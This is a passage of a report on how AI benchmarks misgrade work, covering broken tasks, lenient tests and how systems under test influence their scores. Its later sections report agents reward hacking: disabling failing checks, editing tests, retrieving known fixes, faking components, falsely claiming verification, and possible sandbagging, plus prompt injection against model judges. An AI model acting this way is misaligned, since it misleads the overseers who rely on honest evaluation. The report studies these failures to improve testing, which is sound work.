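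That recommendation lasted five months. SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews.

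In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, inspecting the project, running its tests and studying the failed attempts. A researcher then made the final decision, and 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were judged broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation.

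The faults fell into four main categories:

- *overly strict tests*, which enforce implementation details that the instructions do not specify;
- *underspecified prompts*, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer;
- *misleading prompts*, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests;
- *low-coverage tests*, which let incomplete work pass and so cause the opposite error.

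The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

A model can still pass some broken tasks, however. One that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents and researcher judged broken. Low-coverage tests account for only about 30 of the 200, so the model passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirement, remembering it, or meeting it by luck.

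Ansari and colleagues found even higher proportions in physics. For four of their six benchmarks, experts examined only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt and assigned each failure a single cause.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer, wrongly graded | Model's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
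| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **143** | **95** | **12** |

Only 12 of these 250 failures were clearly the model's fault. The 95 in the middle column are definitely false rejections, and nearly all come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which used rule-based graders. The 143 faulty questions are harder to classify, because a model can also make reasoning errors on a badly written question.

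FrontierPhysics had a lower error rate after much more careful preparation. Its organisers accepted 56 of 182 submitted tasks, and specialists reviewed them for ambiguous instructions and unjustified numerical tolerances. To pass, a run must satisfy both a validator and the essential items on a rubric marked by a model judge. The task authors and organisers then read all 168 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that nine had been wrongly marked as failures. Correcting those nine raises the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

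Nine of the 143 recorded failures were actually correct work. Assuming the 25 recorded passes were deserved, the system succeeded 34 times in all, so the checks rejected about a quarter of its correct work. When a system rarely succeeds, a few false rejections can hide a large part of what it can do.

You et al. also warn that contributors sometimes deliberately make a validator or rubric so strict, to keep pass rates low, that an expert's correct solution would fail. This is tempting because a benchmark attracts more interest when leading systems do badly on it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is hard unless somebody has shown that good work can pass.

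Validators can do much better when they test the property that matters instead of comparing an answer with a reference. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the authors examined 76 rejected counterexamples and found only two valid. The sample is small, only one person judged it, and mathematics offers unusually clear conditions to check.

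### Finding false rejections before they affect a score

A tester can catch most of these faults by trying to make the check reject correct work. The four steps below start with the one that takes the least effort.

1. **Run the reference solution.** Besides the solution itself, which Anthropic's engineers advise running, submit trivial variations of it, such as an added full stop or an equivalent fraction. Xin cites a standard evaluation program that accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. For a rubric, the equivalent is to grade an expert's finished work: the physicists' own papers scored 96.2% on average across the 33 FrontierPhysics tasks for which authors supplied them.
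2. **Run several different valid solutions.** The reference solution meets every hidden requirement by definition, so it cannot expose one. The pylint gold patch passes its tests perfectly. Ask people who have seen neither the tests nor the reference to solve the task, or collect attempts from several AI systems and have an expert confirm which ones work. If a valid solution fails, either put the missing requirement in the instructions or remove it from the check.
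3. **Have experts read the failures.** They should first judge the work against the instructions alone, because seeing the reference solution can make its particular choices look necessary. They should also record the cause of each error. A formatting fault may affect hundreds of tasks, and one correction will fix them all, whereas a wrong reference answer usually affects one.
4. **Treat a task that every strong system fails as suspect.** Experts should read these tasks first, especially if the systems all gave the same answer. In the medical audit, there were 94 questions that all twelve models missed and on which at least eight agreed on another answer. The auditors upheld an objection to the question or its reference answer in 59 of them.

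Looking for faulty tasks among those that many models fail saves a great deal of reading, but deleting tasks on that basis alone is risky because some are simply hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test with 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. Researchers re-checked every question that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong reference answers. The other re-checked questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see.

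Systems can also agree on a mistake. After Ansari and colleagues corrected the six physics benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 questions. On one question, about a projectile that explodes in flight, all four attempts applied a rule about the centre of mass to where the fragments landed, although the rule holds only for a single moment and the fragments can land at different times. Deleting such questions would remove the best evidence of what the model cannot do.

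Checking only the tasks that every model fails also misses many faulty ones. According to EconoTimes, of 85 MMLU reference answers that experts had already corrected, all twelve models disagreed with the original versions of only 34, so this check would have missed the other 51.

The choice of which system's failures to audit also matters, because removing questions that one model fails helps that model most. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest of three scores before the physicists' audit, at 26.5%, and the highest afterwards, at 90.2%. A better grader explains much of the rise, but the physicists had looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, so a faulty question that only other models failed would have stayed in.

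A tester can reduce these risks by requiring a written description of a specific defect before changing a task, and by auditing some tasks that the systems passed. *From Small to Large* mixed 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly into the set for review, without telling the auditor which they were. Repairing a task is also better than deleting it, where possible. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, Ansari and colleagues had experts review every question, whether or not a model had failed it. They repaired 29 and removed one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grader.

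## When validators accept faulty work

False acceptances stay hidden even longer than false rejections because people rarely complain about passes they didn't deserve. To find them, someone has to examine the work that passed and look for what the check missed. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2026, mostly for code. A better check would catch some of the faults they found, but others depend on what the task was for, and a person has to decide that.

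### Inputs that the check never tries

HumanEval is an early set of 164 small Python problems. One is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the common elements and then turned them into a set, which doesn't keep its contents in order. The numbers came out sorted anyway on HumanEval's few test inputs, so the function passed. Liu, Xia and colleagues showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) that it failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

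The tool EvalPlus uses fuzz testing to find awkward inputs in bulk. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and suggests some. A program then makes small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any new inputs that break the problem's conditions. The reference solution supplies the right output for the rest.

This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@*k* (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes) was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on *k*. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. However, most of the extra tests were redundant. A selection averaging 16 per problem worked almost as well, so the choice of inputs matters more than the number.

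Tests in real projects have the same gaps. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified task about how Django passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches left out the conversion and passed, though they would crash on a password stored as a number. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives a similar case from SymPy, where the human fix raises an error for a point with a complex coordinate and the AI's patch doesn't.

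A better check can catch most faults of this kind if the tester has a trusted solution to compare against, though Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong. The comparison only shows whether the two programs behave differently. The tester still has to decide whether anyone asked for the behaviour in question, and reasonable people might disagree about a case like passwords stored as numbers.

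### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its audit around this distinction. For each passing patch, an AI agent lists the requirements in the task's instructions, looks for ones the patch may break, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The human solution must pass the new test and the patch must fail it. A second agent then judges whether the instructions require the tested behaviour, without using the human solution to interpret them.

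One task in the DeepSWE benchmark was to let programmers assign values to an array in steps, including backwards. A patch copied the values one at a time, which works when they come from another array, as in the official tests. But if the array is 1, 2, 3 and the programmer assigns it to itself in reverse, the patch writes the 1 into the last place before reading the 3 there, and produces 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. Yao and colleagues count this as a fault in the patch, because the instructions ask for backward steps and the tests check them too narrowly.

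Yao and colleagues treat another DeepSWE task differently. It required a program to accept an output format and a file name separated by a colon. The human solution also handles file names that contain a colon, but many patches don't. The instructions don't mention such names and no test includes them, so the researchers blame the instructions and keep the passes.

The count of faulty patches can depend heavily on where a tester draws this line. To save money, Yao and colleagues also ran each new test on every patch for the same task, without judging each failure separately. This raised the share of passing patches they rejected on three benchmarks from 43% to 64%, but their individual audits supported only about half of those rejections. They attribute the disagreement mainly to requirements that the instructions only imply.

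Once somebody has judged that an unwritten expectation is a requirement, a program can test for it. The tester should then add it to the instructions, because a hidden test would create the false rejections described in the previous section.

### How often tests pass faulty code

Estimates of how often validators accept faulty work vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as faulty. Yu and colleagues used a method called SWE-ABS to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified, then re-ran the passing patches from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yao and colleagues audited passing patches by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same benchmark and rejected far fewer. The newer model may make fewer mistakes, but the difference in method probably matters too. When Yao and colleagues ran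 SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their own audit supported only half of its rejections. They note that its tests can reject patches over choices the instructions leave open, such as the exact wording of an error message.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) first told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that passed the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. For each task, he gave the model the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the human fix. It succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. One patch for Django set certain security options only if the files had the names used in the test.

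An earlier version of the audit put the figure at 28.6%, and *Checking the Checkers* still quotes it as 28.5%. Rajan lowered it after finding that on three of the 14 tasks, the supposedly wrong patch was the correct fix. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fooled the tests on 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. Rajan counted a patch as wrong if its behaviour differed in any way from the human fix. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

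These rates describe what the tests permit, and ordinary submissions may be much better, so Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to DeepSWE. His result differs greatly from that of Yao and colleagues.

| Audit | Passing patches checked | What counts as faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 on SWE-bench Verified | Fails any of the strengthened tests | 19.8% |
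| Yao and colleagues | 805 on SWE-bench Verified | Fails a new test of something the instructions require | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | 751 on SWE-Bench Pro | The same | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,848 on DeepSWE | The same | 43.5% |
| Rajan | 1,344 on DeepSWE | Differs from the reference on a stated requirement, and three model reviews call it wrong | 0.9% |

In Rajan's DeepSWE sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions stated. Two model judges agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter model review classed 12 of the 47 as wrong, 20 as harmless and 15 as undecided. Rajan treats the 12 confirmed cases, 0.9% of his sample, as a minimum, and he had left out tasks whose weak tests he had already found. The other audit found differences at a similar rate, so most of the gap between his 0.9% and its 43.5% probably comes from deciding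 which differences matter. Models made that decision in both audits, and neither figure deserves much confidence until developers have read a sample of the disputed patches.

Yao and colleagues report that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts were faulty. This figure has the same weakness, because four-fifths of the attempts they rejected come from DeepSWE.

### Code that passes but that maintainers would not merge

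Tests can show that code works, but a project's maintainers also have to read, extend and support it for years. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any contribution. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't reveal who had written each patch, though a maintainer might have guessed from the style. It also told the maintainers to overlook missing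 tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. In this review, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

Maintainers accept only 68% of patches known to be good, so METR adjusted the AI scores by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model by 68%. If they accept 34% of a model's attempts, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers too.

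On average, the maintainers' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and their unadjusted scores were 35 points below. Those gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that every human patch the maintainers rejected was good, and that they reject good AI patches equally often. If project standards have risen since the original merges, some of those rejections were correct and the adjusted scores are too high. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is too high and the adjusted scores are too low. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, but this matters less. If 60 of a model's 100 attempts pass and the maintainers accept 34 of those,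 the adjusted score is 50%. It drops to about 48% if the maintainers accept one in ten of the bad patches that passed.

The small sample of 47 human patches is a bigger worry, and METR's error margins don't account for it. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between 15 and 29 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 40% of good human work, so the finding that tests are more lenient than maintainers looks solid, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

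The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Better tests could catch many cases of the last two. For quality, a program can enforce formatting rules, but deciding whether a patch fits the project's design takes judgement, and maintainers' judgements vary, as the 68% shows. Fussiness about small points doesn't explain the whole gap. When METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

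The reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 did little better with the maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. GPT-5 had noticeably more quality problems than the Claude models.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The models are also old now, and the study covers one scaffold and three projects. The evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing is weak. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

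METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found most of the tasks it examined faulty, but OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model kept failing. OpenAI also asked whether a task was unfair to correct solutions in general, while METR asked whether particular patches deserved to fail, and a bad patch can deserve to fail even if the test is unfair. METR's maintainers could also reject a working patch for poor style, which would make false rejections look rarer. METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and even in a random sample, one task in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

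### Damage where the check does not look

A validator that checks only one file or one number will miss anything that goes wrong elsewhere. Rajan audited patches that had passed their tests and gone into a training set. One patch, for a login system, removed the requirement for an encrypted connection. Another, for a program that recognises 589 computer languages and file formats, loaded only 400 of them.

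Validators for scientific tasks have similar gaps. In Terminal-Bench-Science, one validator checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table of results, so a table could pass with "not a number" in place of the locations the task asked for.

Rajan found this by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as scaling them, shuffling the rows or filling in a constant, and running the validator on each damaged version. Of 40 validators, 35 rejected everything clearly wrong, four accepted values that were too far off, and the last was the one that ignored the locations. The method needs no language model, and it caught faults that an AI agent told to cheat had missed. It works best where the tester can easily see that the damaged output is wrong.

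A better check could catch most damage of this kind. A tester can run the project's full set of tests instead of a few files, and compare everything that should have stayed the same before and after the attempt. Someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. Rajan multiplied every value in a map of magnetic properties by 1.34, and one of the 40 validators still passed it. He left that validator unchanged because only a specialist can say how far the standard method may underestimate. Tolerances in mathematics checkers can also be surprisingly loose. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Xin's audit found one checker that accepts a whole number off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

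### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A student who makes two mistakes that cancel out will get the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* points out that passing this student is a false acceptance if the test's designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wanted the right answer.

The same survey describes a logic benchmark in which a model must find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker only tests whether the labels are correct. Some models learned to list the labels without finding any rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A better check could catch this by applying the submitted rule to new examples. An argument in ordinary prose usually can't be checked this way, so someone who understands the subject has to read it.

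AI research is an extreme case, because a program can check nearly everything about a paper except whether its conclusions follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

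The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. A validator that re-ran the code would have found little wrong. Yet the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the second study, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". In the other study, David Africa thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results.

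Both papers also ran past the nine-page limit, which a one-line program would have caught.

Model judges did detect many of the deeper problems. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than changing the research design.

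Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Each reviewer had also spent months answering the same question and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model. It does suggest that successful engineering is poor evidence of successful research.

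### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

Lean's proof checker, the kernel, rejects invalid steps, but it can't verify that the formal statement correctly translates the original problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems and found several ways for the translation to go wrong:

- *It can leave part of the problem out.* One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, which is less work.
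- *Its conditions can contradict each other.* One problem involved the smallest period of a repeating pattern, so its Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. But the definition counted zero as a period of everything. Nothing could meet the condition, and from impossible conditions any conclusion follows.
- *Lean's arithmetic can differ from the mathematician's.* For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0. A statement can therefore look right and mean something else.
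- *The original problem can be wrong.* One source gives the solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. Substituting for *y* gives *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, so *x* and *u* should change places.

Automatic checks across 13 versions of the five collections raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. These totals are not error rates, because many versions share problems and half of the proven faults come from how one collection declares its statements.

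Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems that proven faults had made impossible, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't guarantee that the problems are sound.

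A flaw in the software around the kernel can also let through a proof that the kernel never properly checked. An old version of Lean had such a bug, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

Programs are good at spotting a risky subtraction or a set of contradictory conditions, but they can't determine whether a consistent statement is the one its author meant. Language models can help narrow the search. On 92 problems with known faults and corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the mismatches in meaning, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a mathematician still had to check them.

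A proof sometimes exposes a mistake in how the problem was stated. Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, solved number 124 in a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then. A surprisingly easy success is therefore a good reason to check that the problem was stated as intended.

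## How the system under test influences its own result

Aristotle broke no rules when it proved a badly stated problem. But systems also affect the verdicts they receive through choices that have little to do with how well they can do the task. Some of these choices are a normal part of the job, and others are cheating.

### Choices that are part of the job

A system chooses the format of its answer unless the instructions fix it. Zhu and colleagues note that the grading for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, relies on answers starting with "Answer:". They count ignoring a stated format as a real failure, which seems fair, since following instructions is part of most jobs. If the instructions didn't state the format, rejecting a correct answer for not using it is a grading error.

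A system also influences its result by deciding when to stop. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro cut to 642 tasks, gives each attempt 50 minutes and grades whatever patch exists at the deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, and 65 of those patches passed. Counting only work that the agent had declared finished would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 85%. Systems don't usually seem to fail because they give up early. In runs by three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the median failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median success.

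SWE-bench and its successors give an agent nobody to ask when an instruction is unclear. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. They reported "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the hidden test required "Sample". None of the five systems passed until Dan and colleagues added the missing rule, and then all of them did.

Refusing is sometimes the right response, but a check may not distinguish a considered refusal from silence. Some tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, have no answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark's model judge accepted an empty reply to these tasks, so a system that does nothing passes them. In a test of dangerous abilities, by contrast, a refusal can count as a failure even if the system could have done the task.

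Agents also report when they have finished, and these reports may be wrong. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), in its account of unearned passes, describes an agent that needed an entry from a list of artworks. The page it fetched returned only the introduction, but the agent said the article stated the answer directly and claimed to have verified everything. A validator that checks only the final answer would pass this agent if it had guessed correctly.

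Many agents test their own work. For all three open-weight models, running tests after the last edit was correlated with roughly double the odds of success, but agents may be more likely to run final tests when the work is going well. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

An agent can even cause a false rejection by changing test files. In 44 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3, the agent edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The original script then couldn't install the tests, so it recorded a fail regardless of the patch's quality. The repaired script restores such files before installing the tests.

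### Where cheating begins

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers want a task to measure and how they built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Many researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the testers intended.

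Under CAISI's definition, a system can cheat without breaking a stated rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating only if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more often, so AISI suspects that training methods matter as well as ability.

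### Looking up the answer

When a benchmark is built from old bugs, the solutions have already been published, so the system under test may be able to look them up. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer versions of the code to solve two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI models found published answers online. CAISI also found that it had left one Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read.

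Later models did this far more often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, June 2026). The model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's stored history in 9%.

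Cursor then sealed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has reasons to question scores on public ones. But it also published Composer's drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which was the largest of any model. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, though the drop in scores doesn't depend on it.

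The two figures for Opus 4.8 are compatible. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, that is about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving a fix. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Retrieval therefore happens more often than it changes a verdict, although these comparisons are rough because attempts vary and blocking the web also removes legitimate help.

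The rate also depends on the set-up. In a later test with the network open, but with the fixes removed from the stored history, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own project in only 25 of 642 runs. Jain notes that cheating attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Small clues can also prompt an agent to search for an existing fix. On a task about jq, a data-processing tool, the installed copy already contained the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It inferred that somebody had solved it and began looking for the solution.

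All these cases lacked a barrier between the agent and the answer. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of collaborative projects, accidentally gave agents an access token for the private repository that held its reference answers, and a few agents retrieved them.

### Altering what the check reads

A system can also pass without doing the task by changing the evidence, which CAISI calls "grader gaming". In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a particular security flaw and show that they have done so by, for example, making a server stop responding. Some agents instead overwhelmed the server with meaningless data. The validator checked only whether the server was down, not how it had failed. According to CAISI, at least 4.8% of the recorded attempts succeeded this way.

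On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly did not fix the problem. In one, it disabled the check that had been failing. It also edited the test files on eight tasks, which did not affect the results because SWE-bench restores those files before grading.

Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) that SWE-bench protects some files but not others that can change the test results. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, had a simpler fault. According to Zhu and colleagues, it kept its tests where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could have scored 100% without doing any of the work.

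Closing one route can lead agents to try another. When Dan and colleagues cut off the network, some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one outside their patch. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling also did it. All of these attempts passed in the environment where the agent had worked but failed in a clean copy. The original benchmark had no clean copy, so it would have passed them all.

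### Addressing the model judge

A model judge receives both its instructions and the submitted work as text. If the tester doesn't separate the two clearly, the judge may follow instructions contained in the submission. Testers can guard against this by marking exactly where the submitted work begins and ends, and by running a trial in which someone tries to mislead the judge.

Wang and colleagues list this among eight types of benchmark flaw but rate the cases they found as less serious than most. It was not the main weakness of any of the ten benchmarks they audited. Only one of the ten, WebArena, used a model judge, so this is weak reassurance.

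### Failing on purpose

A system might also do badly deliberately, for example to appear less dangerous than it is, which researchers call *sandbagging*. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research, reports that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to. This does not show that they do so unprompted.

A pass/fail check can't distinguish a system that is unable to do a task from one that deliberately fails it. Comparing results on similar tasks may help. Zhu and colleagues advise testers to investigate when agents consistently fail easy tasks, mainly because the tasks may be impossible, but deliberate failure could produce the same pattern.

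### When the cheating rule decides the score

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, but METR (2026) also calculated the time horizon under two other rules.

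| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

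METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate. The standard figure has a narrower interval, but it depends on what METR classifies as cheating and which attempts it detects. METR also believes the prompts and exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

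Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The re-runs with GitHub blocked suggest that this is common in coding. The standard rule still makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on a model at work, because a cheated result is usually useless to them. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same rule could make a capable model look safe. Repairing the task and running it again would serve both purposes better than any of the three rules, but it takes time.

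METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### A checklist and an automated attack

Testers can look for these weaknesses before running any system. Zhu and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from earlier audits, 17 existing benchmarks and their own experience. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Several items concern the system's influence: whether testers clear data from earlier attempts, isolate agents from the reference answers, and make model judges resistant to manipulation.

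Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to assess ten benchmarks. All ten had shortcomings in reporting, and the documentation for eight left out weaknesses in their design or implementation. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench while its developers were revising it. One of the benchmark's checks searched a database log for a command without confirming that the command had run. Correcting faults like this reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

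A checklist needs a person to answer it. Wang and colleagues automated the job with BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to find flaws in a benchmark and then tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. It reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. These results show what a determined attacker could do, but they don't measure how often ordinary systems exploit such flaws. Many of the flaws affect a single task, while some affect the whole benchmark.

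A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. On AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro, up to three rounds of repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld the share reached zero, although there may be attacks that BenchJack could not find.

SWE-bench Verified was still easy to exploit after its first repair. Wang and colleagues blame designs that let the agent influence the environment where it is graded. Patching individual faults does little to fix this, so the tester has to move the grader out of that environment.

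### Safeguards, in order

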